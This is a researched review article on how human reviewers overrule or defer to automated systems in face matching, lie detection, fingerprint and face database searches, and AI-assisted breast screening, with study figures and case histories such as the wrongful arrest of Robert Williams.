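Half of the pairs in these experiments showed different people, but very few travellers at a border carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when 50% of pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when 10% were.

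Mueller and colleagues used 160 face pairs, of which only 16 were mismatches. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale, saw the output of a real face recognition program and rated the pair again. They knew that the program's accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. It was right about every pair, so every override was a mistake. Seeing its output improved participants' accuracy, but they often overruled it, and nobody reached 100%.

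One group saw the program's similarity score, and another saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the group that saw only verdicts was more inclined to answer "match", which makes it easier for an impostor to get through. People who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was close to the program's threshold. Those who saw only verdicts changed their ratings about equally for all pairs, and so became too confident about pairs with scores near the threshold.

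Participants showed this leaning even in their first ratings, before they saw the output for that pair. Having reviewers judge each case before seeing the machine's answer keeps that answer from influencing their first judgement, but it cannot remove expectations they have built up from earlier cases.

It is less clear that the verdicts caused the bias towards "match". A third group of 111 people, who never saw the program's output, was about as biased as the group that saw verdicts. The rarity of mismatches may have been enough to produce the bias, and the scores may have reduced it. Whether verdicts increased the bias or scores reduced it, the result supports Mueller and colleagues' recommendation to show reviewers the score. Showing the score is unlikely to raise overall accuracy, since it did not do so here or in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

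### Judging lies with full or limited power to overrule

Participants in the face-matching experiments had at least some skill at the task. But in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) studied lie detection, at which unaided people do no better than chance. They collected 1,640 written statements about an activity planned for the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, and others presented somebody else's plan as their own.

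The researchers trained a machine learning classifier on 1,313 of the statements to tell true from false, using counts of words in different categories. They then had 586 people judge 325 of the remaining statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), and paid them extra for each correct judgement. One group judged the statements without the classifier. For a second group, the slider started at the classifier's score and people could move it anywhere. For a third group, the slider also started there, but people could move it by at most 10 points in either direction. About three people in each group judged each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

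The following table counts the statements on which the averaged human judgement and the classifier's were right or wrong.

| Group | Both right | Only classifier right | Only people right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the classifier | 107 | 116 | 55 | 45 |
| Free to overrule | 101 | 114 | 51 | 44 |
| Limited to 10 points | 193 | 28 | 23 | 77 |

When people could overrule the classifier freely, they disagreed with it on 165 of 310 statements and were right on 51 of those (31%). Their final judgements were right on 152 of the 310 statements (49%), while the classifier was right on 215 (69%). Elsewhere the paper gives the group's accuracy as 51%, which does not quite match its counts, but both figures are close to chance.

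The people who were free to overrule the classifier agreed with it on 47% of statements, the same share as those who had never seen its scores. The two groups were also almost equally accurate. The people who could overrule the classifier seem to have given its scores almost no weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

They also erred mostly by believing lies, which Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute to truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. The classifier had identified 76% of the lies and 60% of the true statements. After people freely adjusted its scores, the figures were 25% and 76%. In a screening system, human review like this would clear more honest people but let through about three times as many liars.

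Limiting adjustments to 10 points prevented most of the loss in accuracy. People's final judgements were right on 216 of 321 statements (67%), compared with 221 (69%) for the classifier. The limit worked mainly by reducing the number of disagreements from 165 to 51, since a small adjustment can reverse the classifier's answer only when its score is already near the middle. People were right in 23 of those 51 cases (45%), up from 31% without the limit, but keeping the classifier's answers would still have been more accurate.

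Accuracy fell only slightly, but the types of error changed more. With limited adjustments, the share of lies identified fell from 76% to 60%, while the share of true statements identified rose from 60% to 74%. An organisation that considers a missed lie much worse than a false accusation would count this as a serious loss.

Human judgement did not help with the classifier's uncertain cases either. For 180 statements, the classifier put the probability of a lie between 40% and 60%, and it was right about 62% of them. The group limited to 10 points was right about 59%, and the group with full freedom about 55%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign of an improvement.

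### Why averaging can help where overruling hurts

A person's judgement can also be combined with the machine's instead of replacing it. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), a study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 184 people and four face recognition algorithms on the same 20 difficult pairs of face images. The participants included 57 forensic examiners, who write reports for courts, and 30 reviewers, who make quicker decisions in areas such as visa applications. People rated each pair on a seven-point scale without seeing an algorithm's answer, and the researchers combined the ratings afterwards. According to UNSW, the Australian university that took part, combining one examiner's response with the best algorithm's gave the most accurate results,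 better than either alone.

Averaging accounts for how sure the algorithm and the examiner each are. Suppose both use a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). If the algorithm gives +2.5 and an unsure examiner gives −1, the average is +0.75 and the result is "same". If the algorithm gives +0.5 and a confident examiner gives −2.5, the average is −1 and the result is "different". If the examiner had the final say, the result would be "different" in both cases, because the examiner's level of confidence would not matter.

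Averaging also works better when the two judgements are independent, because errors with different causes partly cancel out. An examiner who has already seen the algorithm's answer may repeat its mistake, and the average would then count that mistake twice.

A simple model shows when an equal average helps. Suppose each side's score is the correct value plus a random error, with standard deviation σ_H for the human and σ_M for the machine. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is (σ_H² + σ_M²)/4. This is smaller than the machine's own variance, σ_M², only if

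σ_H < √3 × σ_M, or about 1.73 σ_M.

A person can therefore be noticeably less accurate than the machine, up to a limit, and still improve the result. If the person's and the machine's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.30 σ_M.

This model suggests that in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, an equal average of the person's and the system's scores would have done better than letting people overrule the system, but worse than the system alone. They measured sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes matches from mismatches, regardless of any bias towards one answer. It was 1.67 for people alone, 3.96 for the system and 2.34 for people using the system. The model predicts about 3.1 for an equal average. The average would have to give the system more weight to beat it, and with about 85% of the weight on the system, the predicted sensitivity is 4.3. These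 predictions are optimistic because they assume the scores are independent, whereas people and the system tended to find the same pairs difficult.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found such a limit in real data. They combined the ratings of 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners, with an algorithm's scores on 84 pairs from the test Carragher and Hancock used. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen mismatched one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

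The algorithm alone scored 0.947, and the average human-algorithm combination scored 0.962. But about a quarter of combinations did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The benefit shrank steadily as the gap in accuracy between person and algorithm grew. People who scored up to 0.092 below the algorithm could still improve the result, but most of those further behind made it worse.

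In their reanalysis of the 2018 test, the algorithm alone scored 0.958. Averaging its judgments with those of one participant at a time gave a median score of 0.969 across the 184 participants, but the weakest participants pulled the mean down to 0.944. In that experiment, averaging therefore helped only when the human partner was competent.

Phillips and colleagues propose combining a person's judgement with the algorithm's only when their accuracy is close enough, and otherwise using the algorithm's answer alone. This raised the mean to 0.969 on the 84-pair test and 0.975 on the 2018 test. Those gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same results they used to measure the improvement. An organisation would also need to test each reviewer's accuracy to apply this rule.

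Averaging people's ratings with the classifier's would do little for lie detection. People who judged the statements without the classifier had an AUC of 0.52, against 0.75 for the classifier, so their ratings would have added mostly noise under any method of combining the two. In face matching, by contrast, people have useful information but tend to use it badly when they make the final decision.

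Averaging also doesn't suit every kind of review. It requires a human judgement on every case, including the easy ones, and someone may still need to step in when the machine makes an absurd mistake. Carragher and Hancock suggest weighting the human and machine judgements by their past accuracy, while keeping a way for the operator to report such mistakes.

### Do the results apply to trained examiners?

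The main objection to the overruling experiments is that they tested the wrong people under artificial conditions. Participants were untrained, worked online for small payments and saw only two photographs or a short text. A border officer can question a traveller, and an investigator can check whether a claimed trip is possible. Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge that their judges may have lacked the background knowledge to spot an implausible plan. Information from questioning, checks or background knowledge could make human judgements more accurate and more independent of the machine's.

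Job experience alone is a weak answer to this objection. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and were no more accurate than students.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave an international proficiency test of 20 difficult comparisons to 16 forensic face examiners, 19 forensic laboratories, 106 novices and 10 face recognition networks. Measured by AUC, examiners scored higher than the networks (91.0% against 87.6%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Novices scored 76.2%, and laboratories, which submitted group decisions, scored 97.4%. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, far longer than the few seconds or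 minutes available at a border.

Examiners were also cautious. They answered "inconclusive" in 9.1% of comparisons and never wrongly declared a match with high confidence. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, were about as accurate overall, but nearly a third of their errors were high-confidence false matches. If reviewers are most likely to overrule the system when they are confident, the examiners' caution should make their overrides more reliable.

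Towler and colleagues found another reason to combine examiners with machines. Among pairs showing different people, those that humans rated as more alike tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks (an average correlation of −0.19). Averages of human and network scores almost always beat averages of human scores alone. The negative correlation is stronger evidence of independence than the correlations in Carragher and Hancock's study, although it comes from only seven pairs.

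These results show that trained examiners can contribute, but not how well they would use the power to overrule the networks, because the examiners never saw the networks' answers. If an examiner and a program are equally accurate and the examiner ignores the program's answer, each will be right in half of their disagreements. To do better than that, examiners would have to recognise when their own doubts are justified, and the untrained participants were poor at this. Carragher and Hancock call for tests with people who use face recognition at work, such as border officers.

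## Fingerprint and face searches: examiners who follow the ranked list

In the face-matching experiments, people compared one pair of photographs at a time. Police, however, often start with a fingerprint or a camera image and no suspect, so they search a database for possible matches. The computer returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and an examiner decides whether any of them is the right person.

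### How a search divides the decision

Most police forces search fingerprints with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The software or an examiner marks features of the crime-scene print, such as places where ridges end or fork, and the system looks for a similar arrangement among the prints on file. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023), examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates with the print. Face searches work similarly, but the candidate lists can contain hundreds of people.

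The examiner formally makes the final decision and can reject every candidate, but cannot choose someone the system left off the list. The system in effect flags each candidate, and nobody looks at the rest of the database. If the true source appears on the list in 90% of searches and examiners recognise it in 92.5% of those, the detection rate is about 83%. When the system leaves the source out, an examiner who correctly rejects every candidate cannot tell that the search failed.

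The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) points out that fingerprint search systems find the most similar prints and were not designed to determine whether two prints come from the same finger, so a high rank does not establish a match. In a 2010 test by NIST, the best system put the true match first for only 66.7% of 1,114 crime-scene prints. Newer systems do better, but Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of true matches are at the top, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them.

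### Changing the order of fingerprint candidates

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's position on the list affects the examiner's decision. They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, an average of 160 lists per examiner. When a list included the true match, they put the match first, last or close to one end. An examiner who relied only on the ridges would reach the same conclusion wherever the print appeared.

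A candidate's position on the list affected how long examiners spent on the comparison and how often they missed a true match. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, and they made some even though the true match was further down. Such an error implicates an innocent person and misses the real source.

Dror and Wertheim found that the similarity scores of the matching prints had no such effect, although Gibb and Riemen cite the experiment as evidence that both position and score can influence examiners. A laboratory that hid the scores but kept the order would therefore leave the more influential cue in place.

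It is less certain that position alone caused the false identifications. Dror and Wertheim describe moving the matching print but don't mention reordering the other candidates. If those candidates stayed in their original order, the ones near the top were also most like the crime-scene print, and that resemblance may have caused some of the errors there. Resemblance doesn't explain why position affected decisions about the true match, which was equally similar to the crime-scene print wherever it appeared.

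### Random scores and biographies in a face search

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) ran a related experiment with 149 members of the public. Participants compared a surveillance image with three faces that a search had supposedly returned, rated how similar each face was, and chose the perpetrator or "none of them". All three candidates were presumably innocent people who resembled the perpetrator, so choosing any of them was an error.

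Each participant did this twice. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three faces. In the other, they randomly described one man as having convictions for similar crimes, one as already in prison at the time of the crime and one as a former member of the US Coast Guard.

| Information attached at random | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
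|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Participants rated a face as more similar when it had a higher score, but they were not more likely to choose it. The criminal record affected ratings less than the score did, but it affected choices much more. Of the 84 people who identified someone in the criminal-record task, 43 chose the man with the record, compared with the 28 expected by chance. The record therefore led to about 15 extra accusations, equal to a tenth of all participants.

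The difference between scores and biographies is hard to interpret, because the faces were all white in the score task and all Black in the biography task. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, which may have left more room for bias in the biography task. The three scores may also have seemed too close together to base a choice on. Many participants were inattentive, and only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. This may explain why 22 people accused a man who had supposedly been in prison at the time.

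None of the participants was a professional examiner, and no list contained the real perpetrator, so the experiment cannot show how the cues affect correct identifications. In real searches a score carries some information, and following it would sometimes help, but a criminal record is not evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. Even if the record happens to point to the right person, an investigator who already knows about it and treats the examiner's opinion as separate evidence counts the record twice.

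### How accurate professionals are with candidate lists

Professional examiners also make many errors on these lists. In a 2015 experiment, White, Dunn and colleagues gave facial examiners the eight most similar passport photographs from a database of more than a million. The examiners picked out the right person about 70% of the time (summarised in Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*).

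In a 2018 study that Argueta and colleagues also describe, Heyer and colleagues tested Australian government face examiners on lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. With longer lists, the examiners correctly identified fewer people and made more false identifications. A longer list is more likely to include the true match, but the examiner is less likely to recognise it. The best length depends on which effect is larger, so an agency cannot choose it from the software's accuracy alone.

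Better software can also make the examiner's task harder. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared lists from older and newer face recognition programs. The newer programs' lists contained more convincing look-alikes, and examiners did worse both at choosing the right person when the list included them and at rejecting everyone when it didn't. This makes the examiner a weaker check on the program's false candidates, although the search as a whole may still improve because a better program includes the true match more often.

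### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A loss-prevention worker reviewed the video and saw a Black man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the footage to the Michigan State Police for a face search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams.

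The state police searched about 49 million photographs, and the examiner considered a list of 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was not the thief.

The examiner passed over eight people whom the program had ranked higher, so this was not simply a case of accepting the computer's first suggestion. If the thief was not on the list, the examiner was right to reject 242 of the 243 candidates and wrong about one. That one acceptance led to the arrest of an innocent man, even though a rejection rate of 99.6% would look like vigorous human oversight.

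The search report carried a warning in bold capitals to treat the result as an investigative lead, not as probable cause for arrest, PBS reports. Detectives then showed the loss-prevention worker a six-person photo lineup that included Williams, and the worker picked him. But the worker had not witnessed the theft and was relying on the footage, KPBS (2020) reported. The lineup therefore repeated the comparison that the program and the examiner had already made, using the same video.

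Months later, the police obtained a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested Williams and held him for thirty hours. The city eventually agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules (Ed White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement bars Detroit police from holding a lineup based solely on a face-search lead and requires examiners to disclose anything that makes a search less reliable (ACLU of Michigan, *Facial Recognition*). Indiana has since passed a law that also requires other evidence before a lineup.

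### Why large databases produce convincing errors

Suppose that one unrelated person in a million looks as much like the image as Williams did. If q is that probability and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of finding at least one such look-alike is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

For a database of 24,000 people, this chance is about 2.4%. For a million people it is 63%, and a search of 49 million would find 49 look-alikes on average. The real numbers would be lower, because people of a different sex, age or race rarely count as look-alikes and some people have several photographs on file. But the chance still grows with the database, while the true match, if there is one, looks no more like the image than it would in a smaller database.

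The same resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence after a search than when police already suspected the person for another reason. A one-in-a-million likeness to the thief would have been a remarkable coincidence if a witness had named Williams, but it is unsurprising in a search of 49 million photographs. An examiner who looks only at the two faces sees the same similarity either way, and has to remember that the program selected this face for its similarity.

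Argueta and colleagues tested how database size affects lineups. They had 104 students study photographs of a man until they could recognise him, then showed them six photographs one at a time. In most lineups, they replaced the man with the most similar other person in a database of police photographs. Students picked this look-alike in 8% to 9% of lineups when the database held 500 or 5,000 images, and in 20% when it held 24,000.

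The students who made a selection were also somewhat more confident with the largest database than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10), though the difference between the largest and the smallest was not statistically significant. The database in the Williams search was about 2,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. The students did not choose from a candidate list as an examiner does, but Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to persist when an examiner chooses, because the other top candidates also become more similar as the database grows.

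Fingerprint searches carry the same risk. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* notes that larger databases make true matches easier to find but also return more close non-matches, very similar prints from different people. In an FBI study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners made false identifications at a rate of 0.1%. If that rate applied independently to each of 20 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false identification would be about 2%. If greater similarity among the prints raised the rate to 1%, the chance would be about 18%.

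After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an AFIS search led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner hired by Mayfield all wrongly concluded that a print on a bag of detonators was his. He spent two weeks in custody before investigators found a better match. According to the official inquiry that AAAS quotes, the FBI examiners found as many as ten points of unusual similarity, then began to see further features in the crime-scene print that were not there, because Mayfield's print had suggested them. Since all four examiners agreed, counting disagreements among them would not have revealed the error.

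### Analysing the print first and verifying blind

Examiners can guard against this kind of error by analysing the crime-scene print before they see any candidate. The Dutch police have built this step into their fingerprint system. Gibb and Riemen describe the procedure, but Riemen manages the system, so their account is not independent.

The examiner who starts the search does not assess the result. A second examiner, who sees no names or details of the crime, decides whether any candidate is a possible match. If none is, that examiner adjusts the marked features and searches again, and a third examiner may repeat the process. This gives the police another chance to find a source that the program or an earlier examiner missed.

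A possible match goes to two more examiners, who work without knowing each other's conclusions. Each marks the features of the crime-scene print in green, yellow or red to show their confidence in each feature. The system shows them the candidate's print only after they have locked this analysis. They mark anything they notice afterwards in blue, so that a later reader can see which features the candidate's print may have suggested. The locked analysis is an independent first judgement of what the crime-scene print contains, but not of whether the two prints match.

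Blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, prevents deference to a senior colleague. But it does not make a close non-match look less similar, and both examiners still compare the one print that the search and an earlier examiner selected. They may also guess that a colleague saw a match, since only possible matches reach this stage. Mixing in pairs that are known not to match would make that guess less reliable. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka similarly suggest adding photographs of people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who had already died. These would act as planted errors, because choosing one would be a mistake that the laboratory could count.

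As of 2023, the Dutch system still showed examiners the similarity scores and the ranking. The police were considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but Gibb and Riemen wanted more research on the effects. The ranking helps examiners find true matches quickly, and with a shuffled list they would have to give every candidate the same attention. Stewart and Kukucka propose a compromise for face searches, in which examiners record a decision before seeing the scores and may then revise it, with every change on file. An agency could later check whether the revisions corrected more errors than they introduced.

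If the two Dutch examiners disagree, three others can analyse the prints separately and then discuss them. If they still disagree, the comparison is reported as inconclusive, the most cautious conclusion. This protects suspects from a disputed identification but loses some correct ones. Before the extra work begins, the police ask the forensic unit whether it is necessary. Often it isn't, because other fingerprints have already identified the same person, so many disagreements end without anyone establishing which examiner was right.

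## Breast screening: radiologists who reject an AI flag

Breast screening offers better evidence than forensic casework of who was right when an expert and a machine disagree. Trained readers make real decisions, and the cancers they miss are often found later.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for breast X-rays (mammograms), every two years in Germany and every three in the UK. Two radiologists usually examine each woman's images independently, which is called double reading. If either finds something suspicious, a small group discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. Germany and Sweden call this a consensus discussion or conference, and the UK calls it arbitration. Most recalled women do not have cancer. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear result but before the next screening.

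### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. It used software from Vara, where some of the researchers work. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and at least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women.

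The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total. The radiologist first judged these images independently, without the software's help. If the radiologist recorded them as normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

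| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist read the images as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference then recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, or 52% of those they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although a second reader might have caught some of them.

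Much less is known about the women whose alerts were rejected. Some may have had further tests anyway because the other radiologist found their images suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues write that the rejections may have spared women needless tests or missed chances to find cancer early, and they plan to investigate after two to three years of follow-up. The answer cannot be inferred from the accepted alerts, because radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing ones. But if rejected alerts were only a tenth as likely as accepted ones to point to a cancer, about 22 of these women had cancer.

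Radiologists also overruled the software when it tagged examinations as normal. They sent 8,032 of these examinations to the consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 (about 1%) had cancer. Under the condition given earlier, these recalls did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is worse than about 94 needless recalls.

### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

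The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial lets us directly compare how radiologists respond to an AI system and to each other. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) sorts the cases by who raised the flag.

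| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

In the discussion, radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the AI had. But among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged by one radiologist. The pattern was similar when two radiologists had flagged the mammogram.

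Part of the sixfold difference comes from the recall decision. If radiologists recall only the women with the most worrying AI flags, they will find cancer in a larger share of the women they recall. Counting cancers as a share of all flags, including those that didn't lead to a recall, avoids this problem. After discussion, cancer was found in 1.0% of AI-only flags (19 of 1,886) and 0.5% of flags from one radiologist (9 of 1,858), so by this measure the AI was right about twice as often.

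AI flags would still have led to a higher cancer rate among recalled women if both kinds of flag had led to recall equally often. Had AI-only cases been recalled at the 14.2% rate for flags from one radiologist, 267 women would have been recalled instead of 86. Even if none of the extra 181 had cancer, the cancer rate among those recalled would have been 7.1%, double the rate for flags from one radiologist.

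So the experts did give less weight to the source that was more often right. That doesn't mean they should have recalled more of the women flagged only by the AI, since the extra 181 might all have been healthy. They may instead have been too ready to recall women flagged by a colleague. After discussion, they recalled 29 women for each cancer found when one radiologist's flag was the only one, 40 when both radiologists had flagged the images but the AI had not, and between four and five when only the AI had.

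Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely on decision support differently depending on whether it comes from software or another radiologist. But they acknowledge, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may have flagged signs less obvious to a radiologist. If so, the radiologists may have responded to what they could see in the image, regardless of where the flag came from.

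### Does the label matter?

An experiment at a French hospital helps separate these explanations. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The experiment randomly varied whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI system, and whether the second reader knew which it was. All marks appeared as identical-looking boxes.

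Second readers were more critical of the AI than of human first readers. When AI and human first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading, mainly because second readers removed more of the AI's false alarms. Telling second readers where the first reading came from raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

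Knowing that a flag came from the AI does not seem to explain why second readers dismissed correct ones. They dismissed 13 of the first readers' 316 correct flags, and all 13 came from the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. The numbers are small, but they suggest that radiologists reject some correct AI flags because the signs are faint or the AI's marks are unconvincing.

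Overall, second readers dismissed 206 flags and were right about 193, an override precision of 94%. This figure would not apply to ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer. The readers also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which radiologists normally use to check for changes.

Other screening programmes have recorded what happened when the AI flagged a mammogram that routine reading had not. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied a live service in Aberdeen, where readers saw the AI's result only after routine reading had cleared the woman. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied a German screening unit that sent the AI's flags to the consensus conference.

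| Study | AI-only flags | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 7 | 1.2 |

The German conference recalled about four times as large a share of the AI's flags as the other two groups, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. Its recalls after AI-only flags also led to a cancer diagnosis less often than recalls from ordinary double reading, where the rate was 15%. The studies used different software and populations and found few cancers, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that recalling many more of the women in the Swedish trial would have found few more cancers at the time.

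The Aberdeen readers dismissed flags mostly because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms (54% of dismissals) or because the marked area looked benign (30%). They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. They recalled 0.8% of the women in those short reviews and 17% in reviews that took one to two minutes. Readers naturally spend longer on images that worry them, so this difference does not show that haste led to dismissals. In four of the 11 cancer cases, arbiters had already cleared the woman without the AI's opinion, so the flag led readers to reverse some of their own earlier decisions.

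### Why a rejected flag looks correct

Women who are recalled get tests that can confirm or rule out cancer, but those whose flags are dismissed usually go home without them. This creates verification bias, a distortion that arises when the decision being studied also determines who gets the definitive test. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists dismissed 1,800 AI-only flags in discussion. If 2% of those women had cancer, 36 dismissals were mistakes and override precision was 98%, but nobody could have identified the mistakes on the day of the decision.

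How researchers classify cases can build the bias into their results. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if tests found no cancer or if the conference recommended no further tests. By that definition, all 712 AI-only flags that the conference dismissed counted as false alarms. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to identify later cancers and that their results may therefore understate the AI's value. The same problem affects tests of software on old screening records, where a mammogram that only the AI flags usually belongs to a woman who was not recalled for further tests.

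Long follow-up reveals many of the hidden errors. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London and 39 months of follow-up records. It compared the original two human readers with the first human reader paired with an AI system from Google, which employs some of the researchers. Pairs of readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would at work, but their decisions did not affect patients.

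The readers correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Routine screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Override precision, the share of overrides that were correct, was therefore 96%. Without the follow-up, only the 13 cancers found at the original screening would have counted as mistakes, and precision would have appeared to be 99.5%.

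Even at 96%, overruling the AI reduced total harm only if a missed cancer was less than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. A screening programme could reasonably judge it to be more or less than that, particularly as some of the 93 cancers may have been undetectable at the time.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The table counts women whose cancer appeared between screenings or at the next round. A flag here means at least one reader, human or AI, recommended recall at the original screening.

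| First reading | Later cancers | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 371 | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and the AI | 371 | 124 | 31 |

Arbitrators upheld 41% of these early flags in the workflow with two human readers and 25% in the workflow with the AI. This resembles the asymmetry in ScreenTrustCAD, but here researchers knew that every woman in the comparison had cancer or would develop it. The workflow with the AI was still no worse overall than two human readers, and it halved the initial human readings of images the AI could process.

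The AI's marks explain part of the difference. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was, or later appeared, in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who dismissed the mark had judged that spot correctly. In another 20, it had marked the cancer and harmless areas, and in four it had marked one cancer but missed another. The remaining 24, in which it had marked only the cancer, are the clearest cases of experts rejecting good advice.

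Readers also considered earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, and for about two thirds of those women, the readers said the earlier images had changed their decision. A lack of change over three years was relevant information, but readers sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it. Warren and colleagues suggest having the software use earlier images and show its confidence in each mark, and telling readers how past cases turned out.

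### Interval cancers that the software had flagged

Larger studies confirm that AI often flags mammograms of women who later develop interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same Google system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, and the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* evaluated a different system in Norway and found that 38% of interval cancers were among the 10% of examinations with the highest scores, and 8.1% were among the top 1%.

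Acting on all those scores would mean recalling many healthy women. In a recent Swedish trial, 1.76 women in 1,000 developed an interval cancer after standard double reading. At that rate, if 10,000 women were screened, the AI's top 10% would be 1,000 women, about seven of whom would later develop an interval cancer. Some of the others would have cancers that radiologists already find, but radiologists would still be right to dismiss most of the remaining flags.

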